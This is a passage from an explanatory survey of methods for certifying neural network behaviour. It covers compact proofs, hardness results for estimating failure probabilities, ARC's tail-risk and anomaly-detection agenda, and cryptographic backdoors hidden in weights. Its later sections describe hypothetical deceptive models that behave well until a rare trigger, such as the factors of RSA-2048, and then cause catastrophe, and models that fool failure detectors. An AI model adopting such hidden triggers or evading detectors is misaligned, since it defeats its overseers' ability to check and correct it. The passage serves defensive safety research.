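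Bounding parts of a calculation separately can give a much weaker bound than bounding them together. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The proofs reduce this gap by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

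Compact proofs save much more computation on longer lists. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For lists of 20, checking every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The researchers had to estimate the true accuracy of those models by sampling, which gave about 99.5%. A sample of 10,000 lists typically gives an error of less than 0.1 percentage points, so sampling is far more precise than the proof if statistical confidence is enough. But the proof bounds the accuracy on many separate groups of lists, so it can give a bound for any other distribution over the same lists.

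### More understanding, shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, which were checking every list, the cubic proof and 100 versions of the sub-cubic proof. They measured how much understanding each strategy uses by its unexplained dimensionality, which is the count of numbers that must still be looked up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Checking every list treats the model as a table with 64 outputs for each of 64⁴ lists, which is 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter.

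The researchers found no way to bound the OV circuit with less computation than multiplying out its matrices, and they also couldn't explain how those matrices copy 64 different numbers using only 32 dimensions. Because the proofs still needed this multiplication, simplifying the attention scores barely changed the total number of operations. Most of the evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it therefore comes from the large differences between the three main types of proof.

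They also found that explanations closer to the model's real behaviour gave tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, in which the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number. A matrix's singular values measure the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to it, and in these models the largest singular value is on average 620 times the second largest, with a standard deviation of 130 between models. Models with a higher ratio fit the explanation better and tended to get tighter bounds from the same proof. For one group of proofs, an increase of 130 in the ratio was associated with a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

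When all the strategies are combined, however, proofs that use more of the explanation tend to have worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that relies more on the explanation is shorter but discards more detail, and some of that detail affects the model's answers.

### Errors with no known structure

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues subtracted the patterns they understood from the weights, the remainder looked like noise. A proof has to assume that these small residues combine in the worst possible way unless it can show that they don't.

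Suppose there are m residues and each raises or lowers an output by e. In the worst case, they all shift the output in the same direction, and the total error is m·e. If they are independent and equally likely to raise or lower it, their variances add up to m·e², so the typical error is only √m·e. With m = 10,000 and e = 0.001, the worst-case error is 10 and the typical error is 0.1. If the correct answer leads by 1, the model is almost certainly right, but a proof that allows for an error of 10 can't establish that.

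The attention scores have the same problem. The table of scores is the product of four matrices, and removing the strongest patterns from each leaves a residue that is a product of four noise-like matrices. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, this residue changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. These scores are on a scale where increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the residue is harmless. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, and the cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

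| How the proof bounds the residue | Bound | Equivalent difference between numbers in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiplying three and bounding the effect of the fourth | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Using only the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Bounding the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Using only the sum of squared entries in each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

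The numbers in a list can differ by at most 63, so an error equivalent to 390 would make the bound useless. Even changing 5.67 to 97, with the rest of the proof the same, lowers this model's proven accuracy from 64% to 29%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate. Their model had only one layer, and in deeper networks a worst-case bound can grow at every layer.

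### Replacing the worst case with a heuristic

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst-case assumptions to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", citing Christiano, Neyman and Xu, but don't develop the idea further. A simple version would keep the proof for the parts of the model with a known structure and apply the presumption of independence to the residue. In the example with 10,000 residues, allowing for an error several times larger than 0.1 would be enough, and that is still well below the lead of 1.

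The result would be an estimate and no longer a bound. If every pair of residues had a correlation of 0.01, the typical total error would rise from 0.1 to about 1, which is as large as the lead. A worst-case proof allows for such correlations.

The heuristic version would also lose the protection against wrong explanations, so a false claim about the model could make the estimate too high.

### Combining permutations

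In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learns to combine two permutations of five objects into the single permutation that has the same effect. There are 120 permutations, and therefore 14,400 possible pairs. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had argued that these networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that each neuron responds to certain sets of permutations called cosets.

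The new explanation combines elements of both. Each neuron uses vectors from a small set that the permutations rearrange among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Because an ideal network of this kind is symmetric, the correct answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a single run is enough to check them all. The proof constructs this ideal network and bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from its outputs. It then counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds the bound.

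Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to 100% accuracy. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair, and it showed that 45 networks were at least 95% accurate. For about half of the networks, it gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy. The researchers found that many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

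### Addition that wraps around

The Max-of-K models had no MLP layer. MLP layers are harder to summarise because their neurons are nonlinear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU neurons that add two numbers modulo 59, so the total wraps around to 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had worked out what the MLP layer computes, but only by running it on every input.

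Yip and colleagues found that the layer performs numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few multiples of 2π/59 that the network has learned to use. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

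This explanation gives an error bound that covers every input. The part of the curve that needs approximating has a slope of at most 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the integral. Computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons and doesn't involve running the layer on any inputs.

For the four values of k in the main network, the proven upper bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%. The actual errors were 3% to 5%, because rectangles that are too large partly cancel those that are too small. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation with little computation, so they calculate the bounds as if every rectangle's error were in the same direction.

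They trained 151 networks and calculated bounds for the 100 that best matched the expected pattern of frequencies. Where the integration formula was accurate, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These bounds apply only to the error of the MLP layer's approximation, so they don't establish how often the whole network gives the right answer.

### Using proofs to grade explanations

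A compact proof can also test how good an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability. They consider compact proofs promising, partly because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Both measures are necessary, since checking every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything.

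The permutation networks show why a stricter test is useful. Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same changes to a network that the coset explanation can't describe, and the effects were in the same direction. Passing that test was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation.

A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network, even though it correctly describes individual neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. There is no formal procedure for turning an explanation into a proof, so someone else might get a better bound from the same explanation.

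In May 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get useful bounds of this kind for much larger models. They listed a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, whose title suggests changing the network to fit the explanation. If fine-tuning made the residues smaller, the worst-case errors would shrink too. The proof would apply only to the fine-tuned network, so developers would have to deploy that version and accept any loss in performance.

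## What limits any certificate: hardness, hidden behaviour and specification

Better explanations and faster programs could tighten many of the bounds described so far, but some limits apply to every method. The best understood limits come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

### Counting solutions with a ReLU network

A small ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT formula. Suppose the inputs are independent fair bits and the formula is

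(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

The first clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₄) outputs 1 then and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the sum F of their outputs is the number of false clauses. A final neuron computes ReLU(1 − F), which is 1 if the input satisfies the whole formula and 0 if it doesn't.

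The network's average output is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, here 20/32. For a formula with n variables, multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions, so a fast way to compute exact averages would also count solutions quickly.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property is #P-complete. The proof uses a reduction from 3-SAT, for which counting solutions is also #P-complete. An efficient algorithm for any #P-complete problem would yield one for every problem of counting objects that are easy to recognise, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

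Gaussian inputs don't make exact averages easier to compute. Two ReLU neurons can turn a Gaussian input into a bit that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, except on a narrow ramp near zero. If each ramp has width 1/(n·2ⁿ), the ramps change the average by less than half of 2⁻ⁿ, so rounding still recovers the exact count.

### Approximate answers

How hard it is to estimate a failure probability depends on how we measure the error. Sampling estimates any failure probability to within 0.01 with high confidence, even for networks that encode hard formulas. Estimating it to within a constant factor is much harder. If a network encodes a formula with n variables, its failure probability is 0 when the formula has no solution and at least 2⁻ⁿ when it has one. An estimate within a constant factor would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete,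 and most experts doubt that any efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve it.

For a network that encodes a formula, a proof that the failure probability is below 2⁻ⁿ also proves that the formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt that every unsolvable formula has a short proof of this kind. If they are right, some networks that never fail have no short certificate showing it.

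Marzari and colleagues also developed a randomised method for approximate counting. It splits the input region so that each part contains about half of the violations found by sampling, keeps one part at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s splits, multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives an unbiased estimate of the total. Applying Markov's inequality to repeated estimates gives a lower bound on the number of violations, and counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

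On networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting did not finish within 24 hours. The randomised method took about two hours and gave intervals 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points wide, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. But these guarantees are statistical, like those from sampling, and about 7,400 plain samples would give a 99% confidence interval 3 points wide.

### Why average-case results and advice are still possible

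The theorems on cumulant propagation don't contradict these hardness results. They bound the error averaged over Gaussian weights, whereas encoding a hard formula in a network requires specially chosen weights. They also cover only error tolerances that shrink like a power of 1/n, whereas counting solutions requires an accuracy of about 2⁻ⁿ.

The matching sampling principle covers every setting of the weights, but it requires an estimator only to be as accurate as sampling. Under the principle, the estimator could take roughly as long to distinguish one solution from none as it would take to run the network on all 2ⁿ inputs.

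Advice makes the problem easier because the hardness results concern what an algorithm can compute from the weights alone. For example, finding a solution to a formula with 100 variables may be infeasible, but the solution is only 100 bits long and quick to check, so it can be included in the advice.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), aims for an estimate that uses at least as much information as the process that produced the network. Suppose a model fails whenever its input satisfies a certain formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses. If the clauses are random, a reasonable estimate of the failure probability is (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸, which is the exact average over all such formulas. But if training first picked an assignment and then used only clauses that it satisfies, the failure probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10²⁸ times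 the estimate. The training process had the information needed to correct the estimate, so ARC hopes that a parallel process could record it.

Some kinds of structure in a formula can improve an estimate without solving the formula. Suppose a random formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses contains no negations, so assignments with more true variables tend to satisfy more clauses. ARC describes a method that treats the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then averages over that number. This raises the estimated fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula from 6 × 10⁻²⁴ to about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

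Hard cases also restrict how an estimator can represent a network. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 on all N inputs or to be 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest, and that it is infeasible to tell which. A reasonable estimate of its average is 1/(2N). An estimator can't give this answer if it models the network's activations with a distribution that real inputs could produce, because its estimate would be the exact average over some set of inputs, which is zero unless the estimator has found the input where the function is 1.

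If an estimator allows impossible combinations of activations, it could wrongly predict that a network's consistency checks on its own activations sometimes fail. ARC suggests tracking summary statistics, such as moments, that need not come from any actual distribution.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can hide behaviour that no one could feasibly find by inspecting only its weights. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender could still detect a hidden behaviour when an input triggers it. They define the problem as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

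1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger input is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

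The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it, and the defender could not tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. The defender can win with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

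The defender wins by learning from random examples what the function should output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. The examples rarely include an input where f and f* differ, so the predictions usually match f. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof allows about 200,000 examples per prediction and gives an error probability of about 1.5%.

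Rarer triggers are easier to detect in this game because the attacker then needs a more unusual function. But a large network's VC dimension is at least roughly its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee covers only changes that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The general strategy can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. For polynomial-size circuits, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

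Some function classes allow a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k checks deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. On the trigger, f and f* must use at least 40 checks between them, since otherwise they would differ on more than a fraction ε of inputs. At least one of them must then use 20 or more. Since f does so on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, f* almost always does so on the trigger. An alarm that goes off whenever the given tree uses 20 or more checks therefore misses fewer than 0.1% of triggers and has a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

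This defence inspects how the tree reached its answer and needs no examples. Nobody has found anything comparable for trained neural networks.

In response to the impossibility result, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes observing training, as in the "train and explain" version of its conjecture. ARC's Mike Winer proposes that whenever a model learns a fact, the estimator's advice should record it too. For example, a model might learn that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model's plan depended on that fact, the estimator could use it too.

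This would help only people with access to the training process. An outside auditor who receives just the finished weights would have to trust the developer's advice or watch the training.

### Errors in the failure detector

A certificate about a failure detector is only as useful as the detector. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the detector misses 99% of failures but raises no false alarms, a perfect estimate of its average output is 10⁻⁸. If it also raises false alarms on one input in 100,000, the average is about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from harmless outputs.

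ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. To make up for being weaker, the detector would get more time than the model, question the model about its proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

A detector with a small chance of catching each catastrophic action could still be useful, because a model that deliberately attempts such actions would have a higher estimated failure probability than a harmless one. The plan fails if the model can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never catch, or if false alarms are more common than the deliberate failures ARC wants to detect.

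ARC has not prioritized better detectors because it thinks the plan is more likely to fail at estimation. But a certificate would need to bound both the detector's average output and the probability of a failure that the detector misses. If these are at most q and s respectively, the true failure probability is at most q + s. Without a bound on s, the bound on q puts no upper limit on the true failure probability.

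### A different input distribution

A bound on the failure probability for one input distribution gives a bound for another only if we can limit how much the two differ. If no input is more than r times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the total probability of the failing inputs grows by at most a factor of r, so an old bound of p becomes a new bound of rp.

This bound weakens quickly as inputs get longer. Suppose an input has 100 independent tokens, and each token can become at most 10% more likely. Then r can be as large as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and a bound of one in a million becomes 1.4%. At 145 tokens the new bound exceeds 1. If the new distribution includes inputs that were impossible under the old one, no finite r exists.

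There is also no finite r when the mean of a Gaussian moves. The argument behind randomised smoothing still gives a bound. For independent inputs with variance 1, moving the mean by a distance d turns p into at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d).

If each of 100 inputs shifts by 0.1, then d = 1, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 9 × 10⁻⁵. If each shifts by 0.3, it becomes 4%.

Hilton gives distribution shift as the main reason to care about extremely small probabilities. In his example, a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. The failure could therefore be extremely unlikely under the test distribution but happen routinely in 2032.

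For real data, Winer proposes learning the input distribution from samples, then analysing the network mechanistically under the fitted distribution. Samples are needed because mechanistic analysis of a network can't reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. He trusts samples for estimating the input distribution, except where someone has deliberately poisoned the data.

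The proposal needs a prior over possible distributions, such as a family of Gaussians or the outputs of a generative network with unknown weights. Winer says ARC has gone from not knowing how to approach the problem to having a list of specific technical questions, but has barely started on them.

The choice of family matters most for rare failures. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and we estimate the mean from a million samples. The typical error is 0.001, which would raise a bound of 10⁻⁹ by only 0.6%. But we can't confirm from a million samples that the tails are Gaussian. A kind of input that occurs once per million inputs on average would be missing from the sample 37% of the time, and the network might fail on every such input.

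### Training against an estimate

ARC wants to train models to lower their estimated failure probability, which also rewards underestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate networks all have a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The lowest estimate will typically be around 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,700 times too low. Gradient descent could produce much larger errors, because it moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the estimate.

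A worst-case bound avoids this problem. If U is at least the true failure probability for every setting of the weights, then lowering U to 10⁻⁶ guarantees a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶, however training achieved it. But training will favour networks that are easy to bound, which may be less capable. A valid bound on the detector's output also doesn't prevent training from finding harmful outputs that the detector labels safe.

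An average-case guarantee doesn't rule out a large error on a trained network, because training might produce one of the rare networks where the error is large. A statistical bound from sampling remains valid if someone tests the final network on fresh inputs that had no influence on its training.

The "train and explain" conjecture might not solve this problem even if it is true. Under the conjecture, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. But a training algorithm that minimises the estimate needs the explanations while it runs, so the two algorithms depend on each other, and the conjecture doesn't establish that a compatible pair exists.

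### Conditions too rare to estimate

David Matolcsi, whose criticisms the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends, objects that a model could cause harm only under a condition that no useful estimate would cover. In an example he takes from Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored, and then causes a catastrophe. The model could easily check the factors, but nobody could feasibly produce them in advance for a test.

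The chance that a randomly chosen 1,024-bit prime is one of the factors is roughly 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimate of the risk under this distribution would be too small to distinguish from other negligible risks, and training against it would probably not change the model's plan.

One reply is to compare a model's estimated probability of catastrophic failure with a harmless model's rather than a fixed threshold. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so even a small chance of deliberate failure should stand out. This argument doesn't help if the estimator's errors are larger than the probability it needs to detect.

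Hilton suggests using broader test distributions. If testers don't know who will be president in 2032, they can randomise the name and other uncertain details so that at least some combinations are convincing. An estimator might identify three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine that the model fails when all three are active. It could then estimate the probability of that combination without finding an input that produces it.

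Randomising details doesn't help much with RSA-2048, because almost every guess at the factors is wrong. For such cases, Hilton and Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center want distributions that testers can describe but not sample from, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". The failure would be common under that distribution, and an estimator that reasons about the model's structure might detect it without knowing the factors.

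Someone still has to think of the right condition. ARC's adversarial version of training would search for distributions with a high estimated failure probability, but Matolcsi doubts that an automated search could describe realistic inputs well enough. He also worries that the estimates on these distributions would be too unreliable to train against.

ARC's broader answer is that the estimator should include as much knowledge of future inputs as the model has. If the model predicts that the factors will appear in its input one day, the estimate should reflect that prediction. Matolcsi says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the training process does. If it means extracting the model's beliefs about the future, he thinks the proposal returns to ARC's original problem of finding out what a model knows when it may withhold that knowledge.

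### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection would check the reason for each good result, so it wouldn't need to predict a rare trigger. It builds on ARC's earlier idea of explaining why a network's average loss is low and then checking whether the same explanation covers a new input.

In Neyman's outline, C is a failure detector robust enough that model M can fool it only by deliberately trying. ARC would build an explanation of why C normally outputs 0 on the training distribution. A second detector, A, would output 1 whenever C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. Training would then minimise

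E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

which counts an input as a failure if either detector flags it. If the model saw the factors of RSA-2048 and produced a harmful output that fooled C, A should still flag it.

Defining an unusual reason is difficult because a harmless but unfamiliar request may also lead the model to a good output in a new way. If A accepts every new reason, it detects nothing, but if it flags 1% of harmless inputs, the average can't fall below 1%, which would hide any rarer failure.

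Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection than for estimating low probabilities, but he expects it to contribute useful techniques, not a complete solution. Winer thinks a working version would address both deceptive models and models that exploit flaws in their reward. But he says that nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it tries to explain why models achieve a low loss.
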